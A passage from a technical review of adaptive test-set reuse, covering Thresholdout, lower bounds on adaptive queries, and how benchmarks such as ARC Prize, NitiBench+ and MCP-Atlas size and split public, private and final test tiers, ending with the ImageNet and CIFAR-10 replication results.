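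Agreements don't use up the budget because the shared noise γ protects all of them. Replacing one holdout item changes every difference by at most 1/n, so shifting the threshold by 1/n would keep every "agree" result unchanged. The total privacy loss is 2B/(σn), which depends on the number of disagreements allowed, not the number of queries.

The main theorem covers m adaptive queries. Set T to 3τ/4 and σ to τ/(96·ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer the owner gives before the budget runs out is within τ of the query's true mean, provided that the number of holdout items is at least of the order of

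( ln(m/β) / τ² ) · min{ B, √( B · ln( ln(m/β)/τ ) ) }

Only queries whose training mean is more than τ/2 from the true mean use up the budget. The factor on the left is the holdout size that m queries fixed in advance would need, so choosing queries adaptively multiplies the required size by a further factor of about B, or √B for large budgets.

The theorem's constants are very large. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, an error of five points and 95% confidence, the conditions in the proof require about 69 million holdout items. Queries fixed in advance would need about 2,100 items. Giving every query its own fresh set would take about 2.1 million, so the theorem needs fewer items than that approach only beyond roughly 32,000 queries. The proof needs so many items because it uses noise at a scale of only about 0.005 points, which can hide one item only if that item has very little weight.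 The square-root term does not help until the budget exceeds about 25,000.

### A trial on data with no signal

Dwork and colleagues say their settings are not meant for direct use, and they tried smaller ones in a simulation. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the examples formed the training set and half the holdout set.

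The simulated analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label. She kept an attribute only if its correlation had the same sign on both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero on each. She then predicted the label by a vote among the k remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations.

With an ordinary holdout set and k = 500, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. A rough calculation gives the same figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the check by luck, with an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. Adding up 500 such votes raises holdout accuracy from 50% to about 63%. Comparing training and holdout accuracy at the end doesn't reveal the overfitting, because the analyst has already used both sets to choose the attributes.

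Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, though the estimate could be wrong by up to four points when the training and holdout accuracies differed by less than the threshold. For most attributes, the training and holdout correlations differed by less than 0.04, so the analyst usually got back the training value and couldn't select attributes that happened to suit the holdout set. The finished classifier then did well on the training set but scored close to 50% on the holdout set, a difference large enough for Thresholdout to report.

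In another version, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, so the noise did not hide the signal. Both simulations use one simple way of overfitting, with 10,000 independent holdout examples. They show that Thresholdout can work with far fewer holdout examples than the theorem requires, but they don't guarantee that it will.

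### Why about n² queries is the limit

If the owner must answer every query accurately, better noise cannot allow far more than n² queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n², which matches what noisy scores achieve.

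Both proofs describe an analyst who works out which items are in the holdout set. She uses a fingerprinting code, a technique designed to catch film pirates. A studio gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of watermarks. Several customers may mix their copies to disguise the source, but wherever their copies have the same watermark, the pirated copy must have it too. With enough watermarks, the studio can trace at least one of those customers.

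In the attack, the possible data items are the customers and the items in the holdout set are the pirates. Each query assigns a 0 or 1 to every possible item. The owner has to base the answers on the holdout items, so over many queries the answers follow those items' values more closely than the values of others. The analyst uses this to trace holdout items, and she excludes each traced item from later queries. Eventually too few useful items remain for the owner to answer accurately. Hardt and Ullman need about n² queries to trace each of the n items. Steinke and Ullman use a code that traces all n items in about n² queries in total.

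The owner could escape by reading the values that a query gives to items outside the holdout set. The analyst therefore encrypts these values so that only someone holding an item can read its value. The encryption relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it works only if the owner has limited computing power. If each item has on the order of n² binary attributes, the result holds even for an owner with unlimited computing power.

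The attack also requires many more possible items than the owner has sampled. If the holdout set contained nearly every kind of case, its averages would be close to the true ones whatever the analyst asked. The attack further assumes that the analyst knows the whole population in advance, except for which items the owner drew. Few developers know that much, so the theorems establish what an owner can guarantee against any analyst, but are much less informative about how quickly ordinary development makes a test set unreliable.

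Approaching the n² limit also requires enough randomness. Cohen and colleagues extend their result on rules without randomness to an owner who has b random bits. An analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat such an owner within about n·log n + b queries, so approaching n² requires close to n² random bits. Against an analyst with ordinary computing power, the owner can extract a few random bits from the holdout set itself and stretch them with a cryptographic generator. In practice, a standard secure source of random numbers is therefore enough.

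### Answering an easier question

The Ladder avoids the n² limit because its leaderboard error counts only the best submission so far. Thresholdout avoids it by giving holdout information only about queries that overfit the training set. In a fingerprinting attack, it would at first return training means, because random queries have similar averages on both sets. These answers could help the analyst trace only the training items, which she already has. To learn about the holdout items, she must write queries whose averages differ substantially between the two sets, and each of those uses up some of the budget. The total number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, but the budget must stay below about n².

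A leaderboard can lose this protection if users weight several criteria differently. Allouah and Duchi prove this by constructing a long sequence of submissions, each the best so far under some weighting. They hide a new query in each submission, so the leaderboard has to answer every query.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a method that gives even less feedback than Thresholdout. A scientist freely explores one part of the data, proposes hypotheses, and learns only whether each one passes on the holdout set. She stops after k hypotheses pass or after s attempts. If each false hypothesis fixed in advance would pass with probability at most p, the chance that she ever confirms a false one is at most sᵏ·p.

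As Nakkiran and Błasiok acknowledge, this is essentially SparseValidate with a budget for passes instead of failures. Thresholdout uses up part of its budget on every hypothesis that overfits, so a scientist with many bad ideas would soon exhaust it. Suppose an owner considers any program with a true pass rate of 80% or less unacceptable and sets the pass mark at 85%. If the search stops at the first pass, about 2,000 tests keep the risk of a false approval below 5% over 1,000 attempts. Stopping after three passes takes about 4,700 tests.

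Nakkiran and Błasiok propose it as an alternative to preregistration, in which scientists commit to their hypotheses before collecting data. A journal could keep the holdout data and return one bit for each submitted hypothesis. To learn how strong a confirmed effect is, a scientist would need another small holdout set.

Developers of self-improving AI agents face the same problem when an agent reuses a benchmark to decide which changes to keep. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, which returns only the decision on each change and divides the permitted risk among all possible histories of decisions. REUSE makes the counting argument more practical for small suites by replacing loose general bounds with exact finite-sample tests at each promotion, but the agent still doesn't learn how close a rejected change came to passing.

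### Bounds that depend on what the analyst does

An owner who needs numerical answers can still get stronger guarantees than the worst-case theorems provide. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) found that these theorems often give weaker guarantees than splitting the data and using a fresh piece for every query. The theorems gave stronger guarantees than splitting only when both the dataset and the number of queries were large.

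They also measured how loose the bounds are, using the most damaging query they could construct against 5,000 items. For plain noisy scores, the proven bound was at most 2.5 times the error they could cause, even after 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the gap was large and grew with the number of queries. Either a more damaging attack exists or Thresholdout is considerably safer than anyone has proved.

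Their method, Guess and Check, uses this gap. The owner splits the data into a guessing set and a holdout set. For each query, any procedure may use the guessing set to propose an answer and a margin, such as 71% ± 10 points. The owner accepts the guess if it is close enough to the holdout score, leaving room for error in that score. Otherwise, the owner returns a rounded holdout score, and later checks become stricter.

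The margin for error comes from counting the possible transcripts and dividing the permitted risk in advance among every possible number of queries and failures. For the thousandth query on 5,000 holdout items, the simplest version sets a margin of 4.3 points if no guess has failed, so a guess meant to be accurate to within 10 points must lie within 5.7 points of the holdout score. After two failures, each answered to the nearest two points, the margin rises to 6.5 points and the guess must lie within 3.5. The owner needs no fixed query budget, but the margin eventually becomes too wide to be useful.

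In simulations of up to 40,000 queries, Guess and Check answered about a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bounds allowed for noisy scores. With about 2,000 items or more, it also beat data splitting, and with 8,000 or more, it did better still when Thresholdout made the guesses. In one run with 30,000 items, only four of 40,000 guesses failed, and the stated margins were almost always within a factor of two of the real error. But most of the simulated queries were random. Only about 200 were difficult adaptive queries, placed at square-numbered positions, and Rogers and colleagues tuned each method to this pattern. The guarantee holds for any analyst, but one who overfits more often would get fewer useful answers.

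The number of queries can also overstate how adaptive a project is. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) emphasises that the best method depends largely on the number of *rounds*, meaning the length of the longest chain in which each query depends on earlier answers. A developer who scores 500 settings, studies the results and then scores another 500 has made 1,000 queries in two rounds. If she splits 5,000 tests in half and uses one half for each round, all 1,000 scores have a margin of 4.6 points without added noise. If each query depended on the last, splitting the tests this way would leave only five per query.

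### Why Thresholdout suits software suites poorly

Thresholdout needs a training score that is usually close to the true one. A developer who can read the public tests will keep working until the program passes all of them, so the training score is nearly always 100%. If the program passes 82% of the private tests, the 18-point difference uses up one unit of the budget. The next submission will do the same, so a budget of ten lasts for ten submissions. Public tests are also often simpler than private ones, which produces a difference even without overfitting.

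The theorem lets the candidate answer come from any source, so the developer could avoid this by stating the pass rate she expects, as in the SparseValidate example. She would have to predict her own results accurately most of the time.

Noise is a harder problem. In a suite of 200 tests, each test is worth half a point, so keeping ε at 0.05 for a single score requires noise with a scale of ten points. That would hide most of the changes a developer cares about. If the tests come in groups of ten that pass or fail together, the owner has to protect whole groups, which takes ten times as much noise.

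A single verdict for the whole suite is worse, because one test can change it from pass to fail. To make such a verdict private with ε = 0.05, the owner would have to report the wrong result about 49% of the time. The counting rules need no noise and work directly with pass/fail answers.

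## Building the three tiers: contents, sizes and query budgets

The owner of a test suite has to choose how many tests to include, how much feedback to give, and which tests go in which tier. Once the first two are fixed, the counting rules give the possible error of a private score. Contest organisers and benchmark builders have made these choices in quite different ways, and a few changed them after a first version went wrong.

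### What happens when a tier is missing

A developer debugs on the public tests until she finds nothing more to fix, then uses the private tier to check whether her changes also help on other cases. The owner runs the final tier after she stops making changes.

Without a public tier, she has to debug through the private one and can use up a budget of 50 queries on wrong file formats and misread instructions. If the private tier is missing, she tunes the program to tests she can read and doesn't learn that the gains failed to carry over until the final run, when it is too late to choose another version.

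The early competitions on ARC-AGI had no separate final tier. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks in which the solver sees a few grids transformed by an unstated rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the competitions from 2020 to 2024 all scored entrants' work in progress on the same 100 hidden tasks and disclosed about 10,000 scores in total. By the transcript count, ten exact scores on 100 tests are enough to widen the margin to 50 points. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called the repeated scoring a significant risk of overfitting and proposed one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for the final ranking.

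The organisers made that change the following year. ARC Prize (2025) based the live standings on a "semi-private" set and scored entries on the private set once, after the contest closed. Each set had 120 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, with a top score of 24% on the private set.

### Seven designs compared

Codeforces runs timed programming contests. SWE-bench Pro is a collection of software-engineering tasks from Scale AI. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) presents 1,670 Thai legal questions drawn from court decisions. In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest on the platform AIcrowd, entrants submit programs that analyse randomly generated neural networks within a computing budget.

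| Suite | What developers can read | What they learn about hidden tests | How often | What the owner keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Training ratings | Prediction error on the quiz half | Once a day | Test half, used to award prizes |
| Kaggle | Labelled training data | Rounded score and rank | Daily limit | Rest of the test set, scored at the close |
| Codeforces | Sample tests in the problem | Pass, or the first pretest that failed | At any time, but failures cost points | System tests, run after the contest |
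| ARC Prize 2025 | Training and public evaluation tasks | Score on the semi-private set | During the contest | Private set, scored once |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | 50 networks | At least the computation used on 50 others | 50 times a day, later ten | New networks, generated after each phase |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public tasks | Score on tasks from companies' private code | When Scale AI tests a model | A separate held-out set |
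| NitiBench+ | 498 validation items | Scores on 500 test items, overall and by domain | When the organisers test a model | 672 items in reserve |

Whether a hidden set is private or final depends on whether the people who see its scores later test a revised model on it. The 500 test items of NitiBench+ work as a final tier for a model that its maker never revises. If the maker reads the scores for each field of law and trains a successor to do better on the weak ones, the same items are a private tier for the successor. ARC Prize tries to prevent this through its testing policy, which tells AI companies that the evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they should not expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement.

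The Netflix Prize could give frequent feedback because it had so many hidden ratings to test against. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* describes how Netflix split 2.8 million of them at random into one half for feedback and one for judging prizes, without telling contestants which ratings were in which half. At one upload a day, each team could make about 1,000 over the contest. The test half was not quite a one-use tier, because the rules provided for yearly progress prizes judged on it (Netflix, 2006), but a few prize decisions reveal very little about 1.4 million ratings.

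Even with a test set of that size, the two leading teams tied under the contest's rules, which counted only four decimal places. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives their errors on the test half as 0.856704 and 0.856714. The prize went to the team that had submitted 20 minutes earlier. An owner who expects close finishes should choose a tie-break rule before anyone sees a final score.

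The White-Box Estimation Challenge has no fixed supply of tests, because its organisers can generate as many networks as they want. In reply to a contestant's question (marius_binner, 2026, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*), they said the final ranking would use new networks from unused random seeds. They would choose how many after seeing which entries were eligible, so that the suite could separate close competitors. This is sound if they fix the number before running the final tests. If they kept adding networks until a favoured entry came out ahead, the usual margins would not apply.

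Telling close competitors apart takes many tests. Suppose two programs get different results on 20% of pass/fail tests, and one has a true pass rate two percentage points higher. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 3,900 tests. If the true difference is one point, it takes nearly 16,000.

AIcrowd also limits final entries to two per team, and advises choosing the submissions most likely to generalise over those with the best public scores (*Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date*, 2026). One contestant replied that the written rules had mentioned only a single submission. Allowing two frozen candidates instead of one widens the margin of error on 1,000 final tests only from 4.3 to 4.7 points, but changing a rule during a contest gives entrants a reason to doubt the other rules. For the second phase, AIcrowd cut the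 daily limit from 50 submissions per team to ten (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

### Choosing what goes in each tier

Hidden tests should demand only what the public instructions ask for. If a hidden test expects dates in a format that the instructions never mention, failing it is not evidence that the program is bad. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, applies this rule to test suites for customer-service and similar AI agents. A language model writes the tests from a specification and may include a test only if it can cite the clause that requires the tested behaviour. For each branch of the specification, the main test is visible, while reworded requests and boundary cases are hidden. Between 40% and 70% of the tests are visible.

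Rehan also checks whether the visible tests can find faults. After development, another model plants an error in the agent's instructions, such as allowing a cancellation without an identity check, and the owner checks whether any visible test fails. Across four specifications, the visible tests caught between 86% and 100% of the planted errors. The same exercise is useful for any public tier, because without it, finding a fault that no public test can detect will use up private queries.

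Random assignment makes tiers comparable on average, but the owner should assign whole groups of related tests rather than individual tests. If 40 tests exercise the same date function and 20 of them are public, a developer who gets the public ones to pass has probably got the hidden ones to pass too. *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models recognise signals such as hesitation in recorded conversations, allowed no recording, channel or participant to appear in both the public and the hidden data. In a software suite, a group might be all the tests written from one bug report or generated from one template.

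Grouping also shows how much independent evidence a tier contains. The hidden video set in Social Signal Bench has 2,372 clips, but they come from only 85 recordings. One of its four domains, long two-person conversations, has just four recordings. A margin calculated as if the clips were independent would be much too narrow.

One tier can still get more of the hard groups by chance. The owner can make this less likely by splitting each category separately. Akarajaradwong and colleagues took 29 or 30 test items from each of 17 fields of law and kept the same proportions of amended and repealed law within each field. They drew the validation items the same way and excluded any that shared a question with a test item. When they ran 13 models on both sets, no model's average score differed between the sets by more than 0.16 on a ten-point scale, and the models ranked almost identically on both.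 Before releasing a software suite, an owner can check the tiers the same way, by running several existing programs, including some weak ones, on all of them.

ARC-AGI's history shows why this check is worthwhile. Entrants generally found the first version's public evaluation tasks easier than its hidden ones, and *ARC-AGI-2* notes that scores are hard to interpret when sets differ in difficulty. The designers of the second version calibrated the sets against each other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the third version's public set deliberately leaves out some of the mechanics found in the private set, to discourage developers from tailoring systems to it. The second version had about ten public tasks for each private one, while the third has more private tasks than public ones.

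Withholding some mechanics from the public tier makes tailoring harder, but a drop from public to private scores could then come from unfamiliar mechanics as easily as from overfitting. Sometimes the owner cannot make the tiers match. The public part of Social Signal Bench contains only online videos because its builders could not redistribute recordings of sales calls. Otherwise, the public tier can combine a few tests chosen to explain the task with a random sample from the same pool as the hidden tests. Score comparisons between tiers should exclude the explanatory tests.

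### A worked budget

Suppose an owner has 2,000 hidden tests and puts 1,000 in each hidden tier. The developer may query the private tier 50 times, and each time learns only whether the submission beats her best so far. The run ends early if she reaches five improvements. The margins follow from the same count of transcripts as for Bertran and colleagues' experiments, except that five improvements now share the 5% risk equally:

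| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 49 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 9.4 |

Fifty unrestricted yes/no answers would give a margin of 13.8 points for the last version alone, compared with 4.3 points from one run on the 1,000 final tests.

These numbers limit what the owner can prove with the private tier. If the first version passes 70% of the private tests, the fifth has to pass more than 84.5% for the two intervals not to overlap. A smaller gain may well be real, and the developer should normally keep the better version, but the owner should not announce the gain based on the private score.

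The cap on improvements matters more than the limit on queries. Allowing 500 queries instead of 50, still with five improvements, raises the last margin from 9.4 points to 11.6. Allowing ten improvements in 50 queries raises it from 9.4 to 11.7. An owner can therefore allow a fairly large number of queries, as long as nearly all the answers are "no better". In a ten-week project, the original limit of 50 queries allows five a week, which is enough to check each substantial change but not each edit.

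The owner could also divide the 2,000 tests so that the fifth private score and the final score have the same margin, 7.3 points. This would take about 1,650 private tests and 350 final ones. It is usually a poor choice, because people will quote the final score. If a misleading private score causes the developer to keep the wrong version, the final run will still measure that version correctly. An even split, or one that favours the final tier, is a better default.

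### What this means for small suites

Most hand-written software suites have far fewer than 2,000 tests. The next table keeps the same budget and changes the number of tests in each hidden tier. All margins are in percentage points.

| Tests in the tier | One final run | Fifth improvement | 50 unrestricted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
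| 200 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 29.6 | 43.8 |

With 200 private tests, the fifth improvement could have a true pass rate 21 points below its score. The owner can reduce this margin by giving less feedback. With a limit of twenty queries and two improvements, it would be 13.5 points at the last improvement. But an owner with only 200 hidden tests in total may do better to put them all in the final tier and let the developer set aside some of the public tests as her own validation set.

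Small suites are much more useful for checking programs that should be nearly perfect, for which Hoeffding's inequality is loose. A program with a true pass rate of p passes all n independent tests with probability pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. If a program passes all 200 final tests, its true pass rate is at least 98.5% with 95% confidence. If the fifth improvement passes all 200 private tests, the same calculation gives at least 91.9%, with the risk divided among the 211,876 possible transcripts. A suite of 200 tests is therefore reasonable for checking a program that should pass everything, but poor for ranking programs that pass 70% and 75%.

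Scores from small samples can mislead. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, found that systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks reported an average score of 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on 100 or more. Random variation alone would not raise an average by 27 points, but it can when researchers choose which tasks to run or publish mainly the lucky results. The survey lists task selection as one of the causes. The two groups also contain different systems, so some of the gap may not be inflation.

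### Reading a tier gap

A tier gap is the difference between one submission's scores on two tiers. A program that does better on public tests than on private ones may have been fitted to tests its developer could read. If it does better on private tests than on final ones, fitting to the feedback is a more likely cause. Before drawing either conclusion, the owner has to rule out luck and differences in difficulty between the tiers.

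*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits 1,000 tasks into 500 public and 500 private ones. The tasks test whether an AI agent can find and use the right software tools. Across 20 models, the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. This gap averaged +8.4 points for OpenAI's models, +5.2 for Google's, +4.8 for Anthropic's and +3.8 for the open-source models. The researchers consider these gaps a reason for an audit but not direct evidence of contamination.

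Their caution is justified. For a model that passes about 70% of tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 5.7 points in either direction between two sets of 500, with 95% confidence. OpenAI's gaps of 7.0 to 9.6 points are larger. But all 20 models were tested on the same two sets, and 19 of them did better on the public one, by five or six points on average. If the random split put somewhat easier tasks in the public half, every model's gap would shift together, so the 20 gaps amount to far fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

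The draw of tasks is a weaker explanation for the differences between companies, because a shift shared by all models cancels out when we compare one company's models with another's. OpenAI's models gained 3.6 points more from the public tasks than Anthropic's did. Exposure to the public tasks could cause this, or those tasks may happen to suit one company's way of calling tools. The owner could separate these explanations by writing new tasks of the same kinds or by testing models released before the public tasks existed.

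Akarajaradwong and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion from their baseline. They hold that a new model must already have been exposed to the validation items if it does much better on them than on the test items. Their comparison of 13 models makes it unlikely that the two sets differ in difficulty, so they have better grounds for this conclusion than an owner who has only a random split. But they averaged three answers per question for the 13 models and use only one for most new entries, so somewhat larger gaps will occur by chance. A developer could also produce a gap by tuning a system on the validation set without training the model on it.

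ARC Prize accepts outside submissions only if their scores on the public and semi-private sets agree within 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The policy allows for known differences in difficulty, because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3.

The three-point limit looks too strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system solves 75% of such tasks in the long run, the gap between its scores on two random sets would have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so it would exceed the limit more often than not even without overfitting. Matching the difficulty of the sets reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.11% on the public set, which its developers had used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private set, and describes the gap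 as a sign of limited overfitting. The gap is consistent with anything from no overfitting to ten points of it. The same system's 94.5% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, none of which informed its design, is better evidence that the method works beyond the tasks used for tuning.

A small gap can also be a bad sign. ARC Prize watches for a gap that narrows over time, because this may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked, raising scores on them toward the inflated public scores. But real progress also narrows the gap once systems solve nearly everything in both sets. Readers can't interpret the gap unless researchers publish both scores, and in the ARC survey only 13 of 66 papers did.

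When the private tier returns one bit, the owner can calculate the gap but the developer can't. If the owner warns the developer that the gap looks large, the warning is another answer from the private tests and should count against the query budget.

### Retiring tests and keeping a reserve

A hidden tier needs replacing when its query budget runs out or its contents leak. It can also become useless while still secret. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best single entry in 2020 solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but that all the entries together solved 49%, using variations on brute-force search. The organisers could no longer learn much about reasoning from those tasks. In other fields, the correct answers change. Two years after the release of the first NitiBench, 2.3% of the legal citations in its main set were out of date.

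ARC Prize plans for gradual exposure by releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It calls its main test set semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some leakage is possible.

NitiBench+ instead has a reserve of 672 items, which will replace the test items if they leak. The reserve is larger than the test set but has too few items on securities and finance to match it. The benchmark has only 56 such items, and the test set took 29 or 30 of them, which leaves at most 27 for the validation set and the reserve together. The reserve also received leftover items from pairs that share a question, so a leak of the test set would expose some of the reserve. A safer method is to draw the reserve at the start, in the same way as the test set and with the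 same separation of related items, and to write extra tests for any category that runs short.

Owners often want to give developers the hidden tests that a program failed, so that they can fix the faults. Rehan's method does this in production by making failing hidden tests visible to the model that writes the agent's instructions, which then tries again. This is sensible maintenance, but it makes the remaining tests a biased measure. Suppose a program passes 90 of 100 hidden tests and the owner publishes the ten it failed. The program passes all 90 remaining tests, so its hidden score rises to 100% even though the program hasn't changed. To keep the score valid, the owner has to retire the whole tier or replace the published tests with new ones from the same source.

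A failed final run uses up the final tier for the same developer. Suppose a release requires 90%, and a developer whose program scores 86% improves it and asks for another run. On 1,000 tests, seeing the first score widens the margin of error for the second program from 4.3 points to 7.3. If she also saw which tests failed, even the wider margin is no longer guaranteed. The second run then needs fresh tests, or the owner should report its result as a private-tier score.

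An owner who can't get fresh tests can plan for failure. Suppose the rules allow up to three final attempts, the tier returns only pass or fail, and testing stops at the first pass. Then only three programs can ever reach the tier, and the margin for all of them is 4.9 points. The extra attempts widen the margin only slightly because the owner fixed their number beforehand and revealed so little. If the owner instead decides to allow another attempt after seeing a failure, that margin is no longer guaranteed.

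Running the same frozen submission again is harmless if the machine crashed before returning anything or the owner found a bug in the scoring program, because the submission hasn't been adapted to earlier results. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, contestants reported faults in the tool that measures computation. AIcrowd plans to re-evaluate the affected submissions with a corrected tool before teams choose their final entries.

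### Secrecy and outside checks

Outsiders cannot inspect a hidden test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose to ease this problem by keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, answer keys and scoring rules, while the design covers the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

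Truong and colleagues' main precedent is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need even stricter secrecy, because a company that receives a test through its own service can record every word, while a student forgets most of the questions. They also draw on economic models in which people put less effort into gaming an evaluation when they don't know exactly how it works, though they acknowledge that the results depend on each model's assumptions.

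However, outsiders have to trust the owner of a secret benchmark. Truong and colleagues worry about companies that build a benchmark, run it and also sell services to the firms they rank. Such a company could favour its clients through its choice of questions, perhaps unintentionally, and nobody else could tell. They rate Scale AI's private leaderboards high on protection from gaming but only moderate on trust. NIST, the US standards agency, also keeps the data for its face-recognition tests secret, but they rate those tests higher on trust because NIST is a neutral public body and publishes its protocols and detailed results.

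Publishing the design answers only part of this objection. Outsiders can judge whether the benchmark sets out to measure the right thing, but they cannot check for wrong answers or impossible tasks, because Truong and colleagues' scheme keeps the tasks and answers hidden, along with the pass mark. A reader of the design document could not know that 5% of the answers were wrong.

A random public sample deals with much of this problem. Anyone can inspect the 500 public tasks of MCP-Atlas, and because they were chosen at random, their error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in the hidden half. ARC-AGI-3 lacks this advantage because its public set is unrepresentative by design. Publishing retired tests also helps, although faults are found only after people have relied on the scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says that Kaggle's private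 test data "is never released". An owner can also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden tests before anyone is scored. When the tests later become public, anyone can use the hash to verify that they were not altered.

Independent reviewers can examine material that the public can't see. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its testing policy. It also requires staff to withdraw from decisions about companies in which they have an interest, and it names its donors, who include AI companies. But the panel does not check individual results, so these arrangements protect better against a bad policy than against a mistake in one evaluation.

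Since 2025, ARC Prize has also required contestants to publish their code before they receive a final score, and the rule applies to all three tracks of the 2026 competition. An outsider who doubts a winning score can write new puzzles and run the winner's program on them without seeing the hidden set.

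## How much reused test sets overfit in practice

The margins used to size the tiers have to hold against every analyst, including one who writes submissions only to extract labels. Most analysts are trying to build something that works. Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for a decade or more, and their scores have usually been far more accurate than worst-case theory can guarantee. The real entries in the photo contest that Blum and Hardt replayed showed almost no overfitting, although in a contest of that size the improved boosting attack could use exact accuracy scores to make random guesses look about 76% accurate.

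### Two test sets rebuilt

One way to look for overfitting is to score old models on new test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often tuning their models directly on the test images.

The team repeated the steps that had produced the original test sets. An earlier paper on the project, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), gives the dataset's well-documented origin as one reason for choosing it. CIFAR-10's images came from a larger public collection, so the team drew new images from that collection and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team gathered photographs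 uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and at least ten paid workers judged each one under the original instructions. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every model did worse on the new images. The table gives the accuracy of some of them.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
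| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking hardly changed, however, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

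ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

An extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set therefore corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, we would expect slopes below 1. Later models came after more rounds of tuning, so their old scores should be the most inflated, and part of each gain should disappear on new images.

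### Why a lower score need not mean overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the drop for any one model into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on images like the old ones) + (true accuracy on images like the old ones − true accuracy on images like the new ones) + (true accuracy on images like the new ones − new score)

The first part combines the effect of adapting to the old test set with ordinary luck. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image. The third is luck in drawing the new test set, which for 10,000 images is at most about one point, with 95% confidence. One model's scores can't separate the first two parts, so the argument from the slopes needs many models.

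A further experiment showed how much image difficulty affects accuracy. The team recorded each candidate image's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, and built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. The set closest to the original had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. The second set included only images with a frequency of at least 0.7. Its average frequency was 0.85, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. The third set used the most frequently chosen images, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The team had removed mislabelled images from all three sets, so choosing different correctly labelled photographs changed accuracy by about 14 points.

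Harder images can also explain slopes above 1. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill s:

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

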